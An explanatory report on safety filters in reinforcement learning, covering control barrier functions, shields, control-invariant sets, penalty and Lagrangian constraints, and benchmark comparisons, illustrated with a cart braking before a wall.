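# Control barrier functions, shields and per-step safety constraints in reinforcement learning

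## What a per-step safety check does

A per-step safety check is a program that sits between an automatic controller and the machine it controls. At each time step, it checks whether the controller's chosen action would lead towards a state that the designers have forbidden, and changes the action if it would. Such a program is generally called a safety filter. Engineers have put safety filters on cars, aircraft and walking robots, and interest in them has grown with reinforcement learning, which produces controllers that are usually too complex to verify directly. The two main kinds of filter in this report are control barrier functions, which suit continuous actions such as a motor torque, and shields, which suit a choice from a finite list.

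Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives the standard set-up. At each time step a learning program, the agent, observes the state of its environment (for a vehicle, perhaps its position and speed) and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state, possibly with some randomness, and the agent receives a number, the reward. The policy is the learned rule that maps what the agent observes to an action. Training adjusts the policy to maximise the expected value of the return, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later rewards. Most training is divided into episodes, which begin at some starting state and end at a time limit or when something goes wrong.

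The agent starts without knowing which actions lead to reward, so it has to explore by trying actions that look worse than its current best guess, or random ones, in case they turn out better. Guerrier, Fouad and Beltrame (2024), in *Learning Control Barrier Functions and their application in Reinforcement Learning*, trace the safety problem to exploration, since some of the actions worth trying for a later reward are dangerous. A heavy penalty for crashing does not solve this, because the agent learns about the penalty by crashing. Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, point out that the agent must break the constraints often enough for the bad outcomes to affect its estimates of earlier actions. One of their motivating cases was data-centre cooling, where temperatures and pressures have to stay below their thresholds from the first moment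 of deployment.

Much training takes place in simulators, where crashes are harmless. But simulators differ from real machines, so a policy that has learned to avoid simulated walls is not guaranteed to avoid real ones. An agent that keeps learning after deployment also keeps exploring, which can cause real crashes.

### The loop with a filter in it

With a filter in place, the policy proposes a nominal action. The filter reads the current state and the nominal action and outputs the executed action, which is the only one the environment receives. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the filter two aims in strict order. It must first enforce the safety constraints and then, subject to those constraints, keep the executed action as close as possible to the nominal one. If the nominal action is acceptable, the filter leaves it unchanged.

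The two main forms of correction are replacement and projection, a distinction made in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026). A replacing filter switches to a fallback policy, such as full braking. A projecting filter solves a small optimisation problem to find the action nearest to the policy's choice that passes the check. If there is a finite list of actions, an action mask can instead remove the disallowed ones before the policy picks, so no correction is needed.

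The nominal action need not come from a learned policy. Hobbs and colleagues open with an incident from May 2016, when a student pilot flying an F-16 over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System detected the coming impact, rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The system needed the aircraft's state, a prediction of where the aircraft was heading, and a recovery manoeuvre, but it had no model of what the pilot was doing or why.

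The filter works the same way whatever produced the action, which is its main attraction for reinforcement learning. Engineers can retrain the policy or make it ten times larger without verifying the filter again. Safety then depends on what the filter itself relies on. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) lists fresh state estimates with justified error bounds, corrective actions that the machine can carry out, and a fallback for when the optimisation fails. Fresh estimates matter because at 5 m/s, a distance reading that is a tenth of a second old is wrong by half a metre.

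### A cart and a wall

The simplest case that shows what a filter has to check is a cart driving straight at a wall. Let d be the distance to the wall in metres and v the speed towards it in metres per second. The policy chooses an acceleration a between −4 and +4 m/s², with positive values speeding the cart up towards the wall, and holds it for a time step of 0.1 s. Ordinary mechanics then gives the next state:

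- next d = d − 0.1v − 0.005a
- next v = v + 0.1a

The unsafe set, meaning the states that the designer has written down as never to be entered, is d < 0.

The obvious filter computes the next state and approves the action if the next d is not negative. Put the cart at d = 1 m with v = 5 m/s. Full acceleration gives a next distance of 0.48 m and full braking gives 0.52 m, so the filter approves every action the policy could propose. Yet a cart braking at 4 m/s² from 5 m/s needs v²/(2 × 4) = 25/8, or about 3.1 m, to stop. It has 1 m. Here is what happens if the policy brakes as hard as it can from the start:

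| Time | Distance | Speed | Next distance under full braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 s | 1.00 m | 5.0 m/s | 0.52 m |
| 0.1 s | 0.52 m | 4.6 m/s | 0.08 m |
| 0.2 s | 0.08 m | 4.2 m/s | −0.32 m |

The check passes at 0.0 s and 0.1 s, even though the crash is already unavoidable in the first row. At 0.2 s it rejects every available action, and the cart hits the wall at about 4.1 m/s.

Hobbs and colleagues analyse the same problem with a car instead of a cart. They call states like these inevitable collision states, in which no constraint is broken yet but no admissible control can prevent a violation. Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, base their account of safety on the general principle that satisfying a constraint at one instant does not guarantee being able to satisfy it later. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) applies this principle beyond vehicles,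 to a conversation in which an AI system's advice breaks no rule when given but leads to an accident in the user's kitchen unless the system specifies a microwave-safe bowl.

### Why the filter defends a control-invariant set

The cart's filter cannot guarantee that it will have an action to approve at the next step. A control-invariant set provides that guarantee. In the discrete-time definition that *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (2026) uses, a set C is a safe control-invariant set if it contains no forbidden state and if, from every state in C, at least one allowed action leads to a state in C.

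This definition implies safety by induction. If the cart is in C now, some action keeps it in C, so a filter that only executes such actions has at least one available. The cart is then in C at the next step, and the same reasoning applies for as long as it runs. The induction fails for the set of all states outside the unsafe set, because that set includes the state at 0.08 m and 4.2 m/s, from which every action takes the cart into the unsafe set.

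For the cart, the right set is easy to find. When the cart is moving towards the wall, the distance left must be at least the stopping distance, so the condition is d ≥ v²/8. When it is standing still or moving away, d ≥ 0 is enough. Full braking reduces the distance left and the stopping distance by the same amount, so a cart that meets the condition and brakes fully will continue to meet it.

A filter that keeps the state in this set acts much earlier than the naive one. Suppose the cart is 4 m from the wall at 5 m/s and the policy proposes full acceleration. The next state would be 3.48 m from the wall at 5.4 m/s. Stopping from that speed takes 3.65 m, so the filter rejects the action while the cart is still most of a second from the wall. The largest acceleration it can accept is about 2.8 m/s², and a projecting filter would execute that instead. If the cart coasts to 3.5 m at 5 m/s,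 it can't safely coast for another step, and the filter accepts only braking at about 1 m/s² or harder.

There are usually many control-invariant sets, and the choice among them determines how much the filter restricts the agent. The set of carts standing still at any d ≥ 0 is control-invariant, since zero acceleration keeps them there. A filter that kept the cart in this set would be safe but would never let it move. At the other extreme is the largest control-invariant set that avoids the forbidden states, which control theorists call the viability kernel. For the cart, it is the set d ≥ v²/8 just described. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) defines a perfect filter as one that changes an action if and only if the action would take the system out of this largest set. When the dynamics are random, the definition requires every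 possible next state to lie inside the set. The viability kernel of a real system can rarely be written as one short formula, so designers often use a smaller control-invariant set.

Looking only one step ahead can be enough. Dalal and colleagues use a filter that predicts the safety-relevant quantities for the next step alone, arguing that actions in the physical systems they study have fairly short-term consequences. In their simulations, they also keep a small positive minimum distance from the boundary, because inertia means the system needs room for evasive action. For the cart, this replaces the curve v²/8 with a fixed buffer. A buffer of 0.5 m, with full braking as soon as the check fails, protects the cart up to 2 m/s. At 5 m/s the buffer would have to be 3.1 m, which is far too cautious for a cart moving at walking pace. The shortcut is reasonable when momentum is small compared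 with the buffer, and that condition has to be checked.

### Two origins

The two traditions behind these filters both define safety as the requirement that bad things do not happen, as opposed to liveness, which requires that good things eventually do. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) traces this definition to Leslie Lamport's 1977 work on the correctness of computer programs.

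Ames and colleagues trace the mathematics of control barrier functions to the 1940s, when Mitio Nagumo studied systems without a control input. He considered a set of states on which some smooth function h is non-negative, and showed that, under mild conditions, the system never leaves the set if and only if h is not decreasing anywhere on the boundary. Researchers rediscovered versions of this result several times, including in the 2000s, when barrier certificates came into use for proving that a given system is safe. Work on viability theory added a controller, moving from sets that a system stays in to sets that a suitable controller can keep it in. The modern control barrier function extends Nagumo's condition from the boundary to the whole set by limiting how fast h may fall at each point. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016), by Ames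 and three co-authors, demonstrated filters of this kind on adaptive cruise control and lane keeping. The name comes from the barrier functions of numerical optimisation, a different tool in which terms are added to an objective to keep a solver away from the edge of the permitted region.

Shields come from formal verification, the branch of computer science that proves properties of hardware and software. In *Shield Synthesis*, Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues (2015) proposed them for circuit designs too complex to verify in full. The shield is a small component attached to the unchanged design, and it enforces only a few critical rules, however complex the rest of the design is. Their example is a traffic-light controller at a crossing, with a shield that ensures that both roads never have green together, that both go red when an emergency vehicle approaches, and that green never passes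 directly from one road to the other.

Alshiekh and colleagues applied the idea to reinforcement learning two years later. They compute the shield in advance from a coarse finite model of the environment and a safety rule in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must always or never happen. They also stress planning ahead, using the example of a car heading for a cliff, which has to slow down long before there is anything abnormal to detect. The set of states that a shield keeps the system in is the finite counterpart of the cart's d ≥ v²/8.

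The word "shield" has since taken on a broader meaning. Hobbs and colleagues report that it is a common name for any filter that operates during training. Oh and colleagues keep the narrower sense, a filter computed over a finite model. That sense is more useful because a shield's guarantee comes from the finite model.

### What "zero violations" can mean

A violation is a step on which the true state breaks a safety constraint. Some papers instead report the number of episodes with at least one such step. If a cart spends fifty steps of one episode in a forbidden zone, the first count is 50 and the second is 1. The two counts are the same when there are no violations.

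The strongest safety guarantee is that no possible run contains a violation. Oh and colleagues call this categorical safety and define it as a probability of exactly 1 that the state never enters the failure set. They prove that a perfect filter provides this guarantee for every policy during learning, including the random initial one, provided that each episode begins inside the largest control-invariant set. A cart that starts 1 m from an obstacle and moves toward it at 5 m/s is outside that set, because braking at 4 m/s² would take 3.1 m to stop it. The proof also applies only to the system as modelled. If the brakes deliver 3 m/s² instead of the modelled 4, the stopping distance from 5 m/s rises to 4.2 m, and the proof no longer guarantees the real cart's safety.

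A weaker claim allows violations but bounds their probability. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) places this between a hard guarantee and mere encouragement: each constraint holds at each time step with at least a stated probability. Because the probability is per step, the risk accumulates over a run. If the steps were independent, a 99.9% chance per step would leave a run of 1,000 steps, or 100 seconds for the cart, free of violations only 37% of the time. For comparison, Hobbs and colleagues cite commercial aviation's threshold for an "extremely improbable" failure, a probability of one in a billion.

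A report of zero violations may also mean only that the experimenters observed none. Dalal and colleagues report this kind of zero from simulations, as does *AutoCost* (2023), where the zero is an average cost per episode. In one of *AutoCost*'s experiments, an established training method reached zero only after the experimenters set its cost limit to −1.0, and its task performance fell sharply. An observed zero is evidence about the conditions tested, and its strength depends on the length of the test. A few hundred episodes without a violation cannot rule out a crash that happens once in a thousand episodes. Oh and colleagues offer both a theorem and an observed zero on a benchmark of simulated robot tasks, and the two should be assessed separately.

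The phrase "zero constraint violation" has more than one meaning. *Learn Zero-Constraint-Violation Policy in Model-Free Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses it for a condition on each state the system visits. In *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021) proved zero constraint violation with high probability for a learning algorithm whose constraint is a budget on the expected total cost of an episode. Under the second meaning, if a crash costs 1 and ends the episode, and the budget is 0.05, a policy that crashes in one episode out of twenty has zero constraint violation.

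## Choosing between a limit on every step and a penalty over the episode

Most methods for safe reinforcement learning build safety into the training objective rather than checking each action (Yun, Li and Azizan, 2026, *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*). Guerrier and colleagues call the results soft constraints, because nothing alters the agent's action while it explores. Soft constraints are easier to set up than a filter and do just as well on some tasks, so it helps to know what a filter adds before building one.

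### The formulas

Ordinary training maximises R(π), the expected return of a policy π. Each step t also has a cost cₜ, for instance 1 if the step is a violation and 0 otherwise, and C(π) is the expected total cost, E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …].

The simplest soft constraint is a fixed penalty. The designer picks a weight λ before training and subtracts λcₜ from the reward at every step, so that training maximises

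R(π) − λC(π).

The learning algorithm stays the same. The hard part is choosing λ, which is an exchange rate between reward and violations.

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) replaces the exchange rate with a budget d:

maximise R(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d.

A budget is easier to reason about than a weight, because it is in units of cost, such as violating steps per episode.

Many algorithms solve a CMDP with a Lagrange multiplier, which turns the constraint back into a penalty and lets training find the weight:

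min over λ ≥ 0 of max over π of R(π) − λ(C(π) − d).

For any given λ, the inner problem is the fixed penalty again, since λd is a constant. Training alternates between improving the policy and updating the weight by

λ ← max(0, λ + α(C(π) − d)),

where α is a step size. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes λ as a learned price of violation, which rises while the policy is over budget and can fall once the policy is safely under it. In the usual implementation, which *SGPC* (2026) sets out, one neural network estimates future reward and another estimates future cost. The policy then maximises estimated reward minus λ times estimated cost. Applied to the standard algorithms SAC and PPO, this recipe gives the common baselines SAC-Lagrangian and PPO-Lagrangian.

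The multiplier aims for a policy that meets the budget at the end of training. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, wanted every intermediate policy to come close to meeting it too. Their algorithm, CPO, uses data from the current policy to estimate how a small change would affect reward and cost, and takes the best change whose estimated cost stays within budget. If no small change would bring the policy within budget, CPO makes an update that only reduces cost. They proved that after a normal update

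C(π) ≤ d + √(2δ)·γε/(1 − γ)²,

where δ limits the size of the update and ε is the largest expected change in cost, over all states, from letting the new policy choose one action. The bound is loose. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the extra term is about 1,400ε. A policy that violates on every single step has a discounted cost of only 100, so the bound rules out nothing once ε exceeds about 0.07. CPO did much better than that in practice, holding the cost close to the limit on simulated robots.

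A per-step constraint has no expectation in it. In the version that Yun and colleagues use, the problem is to

maximise R(π) subject to xₖ being in the safe set at every step k, from every starting state,

where xₖ is the state at step k. Zhao, He and colleagues (2023), in *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write it as a cap on the cost of each individual transition.

Formally, the per-step constraint is a special case of the episode budget. *FISAR* (2020) shows how to convert it for episodes of finite length, by giving each violating step a cost of 1, removing the discount and setting the budget to zero. Because costs cannot be negative, the average can be zero only if violations have probability zero. A designer could therefore ask for per-step safety with a multiplier or with CPO. Yun and colleagues tested whether training achieves this in practice.

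### What an average permits

Suppose each episode lasts 1,000 steps and the budget is an average of 25 violating steps per episode, without discounting. One policy that meets this budget violates the constraint for 25 steps in every episode. Another has no violations in 39 episodes out of 40 but violates the constraint on every step of the fortieth, so its average is also 1,000/40 = 25. The two policies may be equally acceptable if a violation is a temperature slightly above target, but they are not if it is a robot arm pressing on someone's hand.

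Discounting weakens the budget further. With γ = 0.99, a violation at step 500 counts about 0.7% as much as one at the start (0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.007). An undiscounted count avoids this, so it matters which of the two an algorithm constrains.

Real training runs can also include episodes with costs far above the average. *Saute RL* (2022) reports the distribution of costs during training on a simulated car task. CPO and a Lagrangian method both averaged about 17, but the worst 1% of episodes had costs of at least 73 under CPO and 64 under the Lagrangian method. Unconstrained training averaged 20, with a 99th percentile of 68, so the constraints hardly changed the costs of the worst episodes. The paper's own method, which aims to keep almost every episode within the cost limit, averaged 0.22, with a 99th percentile of zero.

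For some quantities, the total is what matters. *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (2022) recommends a cumulative constraint for energy consumption and overuse of resources, and a per-step constraint for avoiding accidents and damage.

### What a penalty has to outweigh

Suppose a delivery robot can take a shortcut that earns 2 extra units of reward but carries a 1% risk of a collision. With a penalty of λ per collision, the shortcut adds 2 − 0.01λ to the expected return, so the optimal policy takes it unless λ is at least 200. Even a penalty of 100, which is 50 times the extra reward, leaves the robot taking the shortcut every time. If the risk were 0.1%, the penalty would have to exceed 2,000 to make the robot avoid the shortcut.

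Since the agent learns about the penalty only by colliding, it may also be slow to notice the risk. After 50 trips through the shortcut, there is still a 60% chance that it has never collided.

A very large λ causes the opposite problem. At 2,000, the optimal policy turns down anything worth 1 unit that carries more than a 0.05% risk, which may include most of the useful things the robot could do. Achiam and colleagues ran into both problems on a task in which a simulated four-legged robot earns reward for running in a wide circle but has to stay within a narrower safe region. With λ set to 1, the policies collected reward but incurred very high costs, and with λ set to 5, they never learned to collect any reward.

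A penalty weight also doesn't carry over from one task to another. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a sweep of eight fixed weights from 0.3 to 1,000. The largest weight up to which the average return stayed above 75% of its unpenalised value was 1 on one navigation task, 10 for a simulated car and 30 for a simulated point robot.

The multiplier λ is meant to reach the right penalty weight automatically, but the shortcut example shows why this can be difficult. Suppose the robot meets the shortcut once per episode and the budget is 0.005 collisions per episode. The best policy within budget takes the shortcut half the time. When λ is below 200, always taking the shortcut maximises the penalised objective, but this puts the policy over budget, so λ rises. When λ is above 200, never taking it maximises the objective, which puts the policy under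 budget, so λ falls. Mixing the two is optimal only when λ is exactly 200, so both λ and the policy tend to oscillate around the target.

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, traced violations during training to such oscillations. The standard update responds only to the accumulated excess cost. They added terms for the current excess and its rate of change, as in an industrial controller, and reported better results on the benchmark Safety Gym. The *Saute RL* experiments found no significant difference between this version and an ordinary Lagrangian method, even after considerable tuning. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) proposes a more general controller for the multiplier, which has so far been tested only in simulation.

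Starting with a high λ is not a reliable fix. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) notes that a multiplier slows learning if it starts too large and allows violations if it starts too small. When Achiam and colleagues started theirs at 1,000 on two simple tasks, the policies met the constraint, but the return could fall substantially. They also argue that a high start only postpones the problem, because the agent may learn something new after λ has come down. On the circle task, their multiplier baseline stayed roughly within its limit until about the 350th update, when the robot learned to run and the cost spiked faster than λ could increase.

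### A comparison on eight tasks

*Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2026) compares a filter, a fixed penalty and a multiplier on eight simulated tasks. Six come from the benchmark Safe-Control-Gym and use three systems: a pole balanced on a moving cart (CartPole), a quadrotor flying in a vertical plane (Quadrotor 2D) and a quadrotor flying in three dimensions (Quadrotor 3D). Each system has one task that involves holding a position and one that involves tracking a path. The other two, Walker and HalfCheetah, are locomotion tasks with a limit on forward speed.

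All three methods used SAC. The filter was a control barrier function with a dynamics model fitted to data, and it was active in both training and testing. The multiplier had a budget of 1% of steps. Kushwaha and Biron trained each method with five random seeds and tested each policy on 50 episodes, for a total of 250 test episodes per method and task. They counted an episode as unsafe if it violated a protected constraint (one that the filter encodes) at least once.

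On CartPole the filter had no unsafe episodes. With the fixed penalty, 6.0% of episodes were unsafe when holding a position and 1.2% when tracking. The multiplier had rates of 3.6% and 9.6%, and SAC with no safety mechanism had 32% and 58%. For both cost-based methods, the spread between seeds was larger than the average, which suggests that one or two bad training runs account for most of the unsafe episodes. On the quadrotor tasks the filter had almost no advantage, because the penalty and the multiplier were unsafe in at most 1% of episodes.

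The filter made more difference during training. On Quadrotor 2D tracking, it had 5.7 violations per 1,000 training steps, compared with 13.8 for the penalty and 24.5 for the multiplier. Over the 200,000 steps of training, that comes to roughly 1,100, 2,800 and 4,900 violations. Even 1,100 would be far too many on a real quadrotor. On Walker, however, the penalty had the fewest training violations.

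Kushwaha and Biron also retrained the penalty method with its weight multiplied by 0.1 and by 10. Each cell below gives the return, then the share of unsafe episodes. For Walker, the return is rounded to the nearest ten, and the second number is the share of steps with a violation.

| Task | Penalty × 0.1 | Penalty × 1 | Penalty × 10 | Multiplier | Filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, holding | 138 / 26% | 118 / 6% | 135 / 0% | 136 / 4% | 136 / 0% |
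| CartPole, tracking | 139 / 56% | 136 / 1% | 135 / 0% | 137 / 10% | 136 / 0% |
| Quadrotor 2D, tracking | 217 / 0% | 209 / 0% | 116 / 1% | 217 / 1% | 214 / 0% |
| Quadrotor 3D, tracking | 205 / 0% | 192 / 0% | 75 / 0% | 204 / 0% | 213 / 0% |
| Walker | 2,880 / 0% | 2,700 / 0% | 900 / 0% | 2,840 / 1.3% | 2,540 / 2.4% |

None of the three penalty weights works well on every task. CartPole needs the heaviest, but that weight cuts the return on the quadrotor tasks by 44% to 61%. The lightest works best for the quadrotors and Walker, but with it more than half of the CartPole tracking episodes are unsafe.

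The same table also supports using penalties. With the best of the three weights on each task, the penalty method is at least as safe as the filter on every task. Its return is within 1% of the filter's on CartPole and higher on Quadrotor 2D tracking and Walker. The filter's return is higher on Quadrotor 3D, but there it encoded only some of the limits, and its policies often broke the others. Choosing the best weight after seeing the test results slightly favors the penalty, and each extra weight requires another full training run, with more violations along the way. Still, for a policy that can train in a simulator, three runs may be less work than building a barrier.

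On one of two further navigation tasks, the filter was unsafe in 26% of episodes, compared with 16% for the multiplier and 6% for the penalty. The penalty's policies were safer partly because they accomplished little, earning about a seventh of the filter's return.

### When the reward pulls out of the safe set

Yun and colleagues used two harder tasks, in which pursuing the reward leads directly to a violation. In the first, a simulated vehicle has to follow a path that swings 2.5 m to either side, but the safe lane extends only 1.8 m. In the second, a quadrotor has to fly a vertical loop whose top is above a 3 m ceiling. They trained each method with ten seeds and tested it on 1,000 episodes per seed. The multiplier method and CPO both had a cost budget of zero, which in theory is equivalent to a per-step constraint.

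The table gives the share of episodes without a violation and the typical tracking error, averaged over the middle half of the ten seeds.

| Method | Lane: safe episodes | Lane: sideways error | Loop: safe episodes | Loop: position error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 1 | 1.8% | 0.53 m | 47.3% | 1.00 m |
| Penalty of 1,000 | 100% | 1.11 m | 99.9% | 1.14 m |
| Multiplier | 30.0% | 0.52 m | 58.6% | 1.94 m |
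| CPO | 64.2% | 2.51 m | 70.0% | 10.62 m |
| Barrier filter | 100% | 1.75 m | 100% | 3.71 m |
| PS2-RL | 100% | 0.53 m | 100% | 0.59 m |

Setting the budget d to zero did not eliminate violations in these runs. Because the cost is never negative, the multiplier can never fall when d = 0, so in principle it keeps rising until the violations stop, but training ended before that happened.

The heavy fixed penalty matched the ordinary barrier filter's safety on the lane task, had about ten fewer safe episodes in 10,000 on the loop, and tracked the path better on both. In the worst loop episode, the quadrotor went 4 mm over the ceiling. The barrier filter tracked badly because its barriers were too restrictive. On the loop, for example, it could correct only the thrust, not the rotation. PS2-RL, the method that Yun and colleagues propose, is also a filter, but it checks whether a learned recovery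 manoeuvre could still bring the vehicle back to a small region known to be safe. It was the only method with full safety and low error on both tasks, but it had the exact equations of the simulated vehicles, which no filter has for a real vehicle.

*GUARD* (2023), an older benchmark, was less favourable to action correction. Lagrangian methods were generally the safest, followed by CPO-based methods. Methods with a separate layer that corrects the policy's actions came last and struggled with complex robots. On robot arms, however, they did well on both reward and safety, while the Lagrangian methods had trouble earning reward. The survey by Zhao and colleagues shows that many correction layers in this literature learn from data which actions are unsafe, so their weak results are little evidence about how a filter with a good model and a verified barrier would perform. *How Does the Lagrangian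 Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* (2026) reports more generally that restricting a policy to an estimated safe set often leads to both low cost and low reward. The paper's modified Lagrangian method stayed within its cost limits on every task tested.

### What speaks for each choice

A penalty or a multiplier needs only a way to score what happened, not a model of the dynamics or a control-invariant set. It is therefore the natural choice when the designer can recognise harm but cannot specify in advance which states lead to it. It also suits quantities that add up, such as energy use or wear. A fixed penalty is simpler than a multiplier and can be very safe if the designer can try several weights. A multiplier makes more sense when the designer can set a meaningful budget. Zhao and colleagues add that methods of this kind learn efficiently because they leave exploration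 unrestricted, but they produce unsafe policies during training.

A filter is worth the extra work when a single violation is unacceptable, or when the agent has to learn on the real machine. It can act before the agent has experienced a crash, and it stays in place after training, whereas a policy trained only with a penalty has nothing to stop a bad action. The added computation is modest. Kushwaha and Biron's filter took at most 0.18 milliseconds per step to solve its optimisation problem, and training took 1.2 to 1.6 times as long as with plain SAC. The main difficulty is that the designer needs a usable model and a barrier that fits it. Designers can also combine the two approaches, using a multiplier for whatever the filter does not encode.

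A filter still needs tuning. Kushwaha and Biron used one set of learner settings for their filter across the Safe-Control-Gym tasks, but they acknowledge that the tuning had moved into the barriers and the margin, which they chose separately for each task. They see the benefit as a protected set that is explicit and testable. An engineer can read a barrier and object that the altitude limit is wrong, but cannot tell from a penalty weight of 30 which states the trained policy will avoid.

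## Building a control barrier function and its filter

A control barrier function (CBF) is a function h that is zero or positive for states inside a control-invariant set and negative outside it. Its value is a safety margin, and a filter tests each action by checking whether it would reduce that margin too fast. To build the filter, a designer writes the constraint as a function, shrinks the permitted region until it is control-invariant and chooses how fast the margin may fall. The filter then solves a small optimisation problem to find the action within that limit that is closest to the proposed one.

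### From the constraint to the barrier

The constraint has to take the form h(x) ≥ 0, where x is the state. The cart must not go through the wall, so the obvious choice is h = d. But this h is positive at 1 m and 5 m/s, where the crash is already unavoidable. The remedy is to subtract the room that the cart needs to save itself, which is its stopping distance under full braking:

h = d − v²/8 when v > 0, and h = d otherwise.

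*Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* uses the same construction for a car that must stay in its lane. A typical American lane leaves the car about 0.9 m of room on either side of the centre. The barrier is the room left on the side the car is drifting towards, minus s²/(2A), where s is the sideways speed and A is the largest sideways acceleration allowed.

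### How fast the margin may fall

Most of the theory assumes that the state changes according to

ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u,

where the dot means a rate of change and u is the action (for the cart, its acceleration a). The term f(x) is what the system does on its own, and g(x)u is the push from the action. By the chain rule, the margin then changes at the rate

ḣ = ∇h·f + (∇h·g)u,

where ∇h is the gradient of h. The action controls only the second term.

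The function h is a control barrier function if, at every state where h ≥ 0, at least one allowed action satisfies

ḣ ≥ −αh,

where α is a positive constant that the designer chooses. With α = 1 per second, a margin of 5 m may shrink at up to 5 m/s and a margin of 0.1 m at up to 0.1 m/s. A margin of zero may not shrink at all.

The condition ḣ + αh ≥ 0 keeps h non-negative. The quantity e^(αt)h changes at the rate e^(αt)(ḣ + αh), which is never negative under this condition. So e^(αt)h never drops below its starting value h(0), and h(t) ≥ e^(−αt)h(0) ≥ 0.

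Requiring ḣ ≥ 0 everywhere would be simpler, but Guerrier and colleagues call this too restrictive, because the system could never give up any of its margin. The cart would have to brake fully whenever it moved towards the wall. The weaker condition avoids this and sacrifices very little. The term αh can also be replaced by any strictly increasing function of h that is zero at zero. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* proves that, if a system never leaves some closed and bounded set, then some function of this kind makes the condition true on that set.

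A controller on a computer acts in steps, and for it there is a discrete version:

h(next) ≥ (1 − η)h(now), with 0 < η ≤ 1.

*Safe Polytope-in-Polytope Motion Planning and Control with Control Barrier Functions* (2026) defines a discrete-time CBF as a function for which, at every state in the set, some allowed action satisfies this inequality. *Predictive Control Barrier Functions for Discrete-Time Linear Systems with Unmodeled Delays* (2025) proves safety by applying the inequality k times, which gives h ≥ (1 − η)^k h(0). This lower bound is nonnegative whenever h(0) is nonnegative.

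With η = 0.1, at least 90% of the margin must remain after each step. With η = 1, the condition is only h(next) ≥ 0, which is the filter that allowed the cart to accelerate at 2.8 m/s² when it was at 4 m and moving at 5 m/s. In that same state, η = 0.1 requires braking at about 3.3 m/s². *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) describes the parameter as adjusting the filter between a permissive invariance check and a damped supervisor that intervenes early. For a short time step T, η is roughly αT, so α = 1 and T = 0.1 s correspond to η = 0.1.

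### The quadratic program and the cart's numbers

At each step, the filter takes the nominal action u_nom and solves

minimise ½‖u − u_nom‖² subject to ∇h·f + (∇h·g)u ≥ −αh and the actuator limits.

The objective is quadratic in u and the constraints are linear, so this is a quadratic program, which standard solvers handle quickly. By 2016, walking robots and scale cars were running controllers in this form 200 to 1,000 times a second. Each additional barrier adds one linear constraint.

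With a single barrier and no actuator limits, the answer has a formula. If the nominal action satisfies the condition, the filter leaves it alone. If it falls short by an amount s, the filter executes

u = u_nom + s(∇h·g)/‖∇h·g‖²,

which is the smallest change that makes up the shortfall.

For the cart, the distance shrinks at rate v and the speed changes at rate u, so

ḣ = −v − (v/4)u.

Requiring this to be at least −αh and solving for u gives

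u ≤ 4αh/v − 4.

If the cart is at d = 10 m with v = 6 m/s, its stopping distance is 36/8 = 4.5 m, so h = 5.5 m. With α = 1, the acceleration limit is 4 × 5.5/6 − 4 ≈ −0.33 m/s². If the policy proposes +2 m/s², the margin would shrink at 6 + 3 = 9 m/s. The condition allows only 5.5 m/s, so the filter replaces +2 with −0.33. The cart starts to slow slightly while it still has more than twice its stopping distance ahead.

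When h is non-negative, the filter can always execute full braking. Setting u = −4 gives ḣ = −v + v = 0, which satisfies ḣ ≥ −αh. This makes h = d − v²/8 a valid barrier for a cart with limited brakes. Outside the set, h is negative, so the limit on u drops below −4 and the brakes cannot meet it. In theory the condition also pulls a system back into the set after a disturbance, but only if the actuators are strong enough.

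The choice of α strongly affects behaviour. The last column below gives the steady speed the filter allows half a metre from the wall. The cart could stop in that distance from 2 m/s.

| α (per second) | Limit on u at 10 m and 6 m/s | Executed if the policy proposes +2 | Steady speed allowed at 0.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −2.17 m/s² | −2.17 m/s² | 0.25 m/s |
| 1 | −0.33 m/s² | −0.33 m/s² | 0.47 m/s |
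| 2 | +3.33 m/s² | +2 m/s² | 0.83 m/s |

With a small α, the filter corrects early and gently, and the cart moves slowly. All three rows are equally safe if the model is exact, since h stays non-negative in each.

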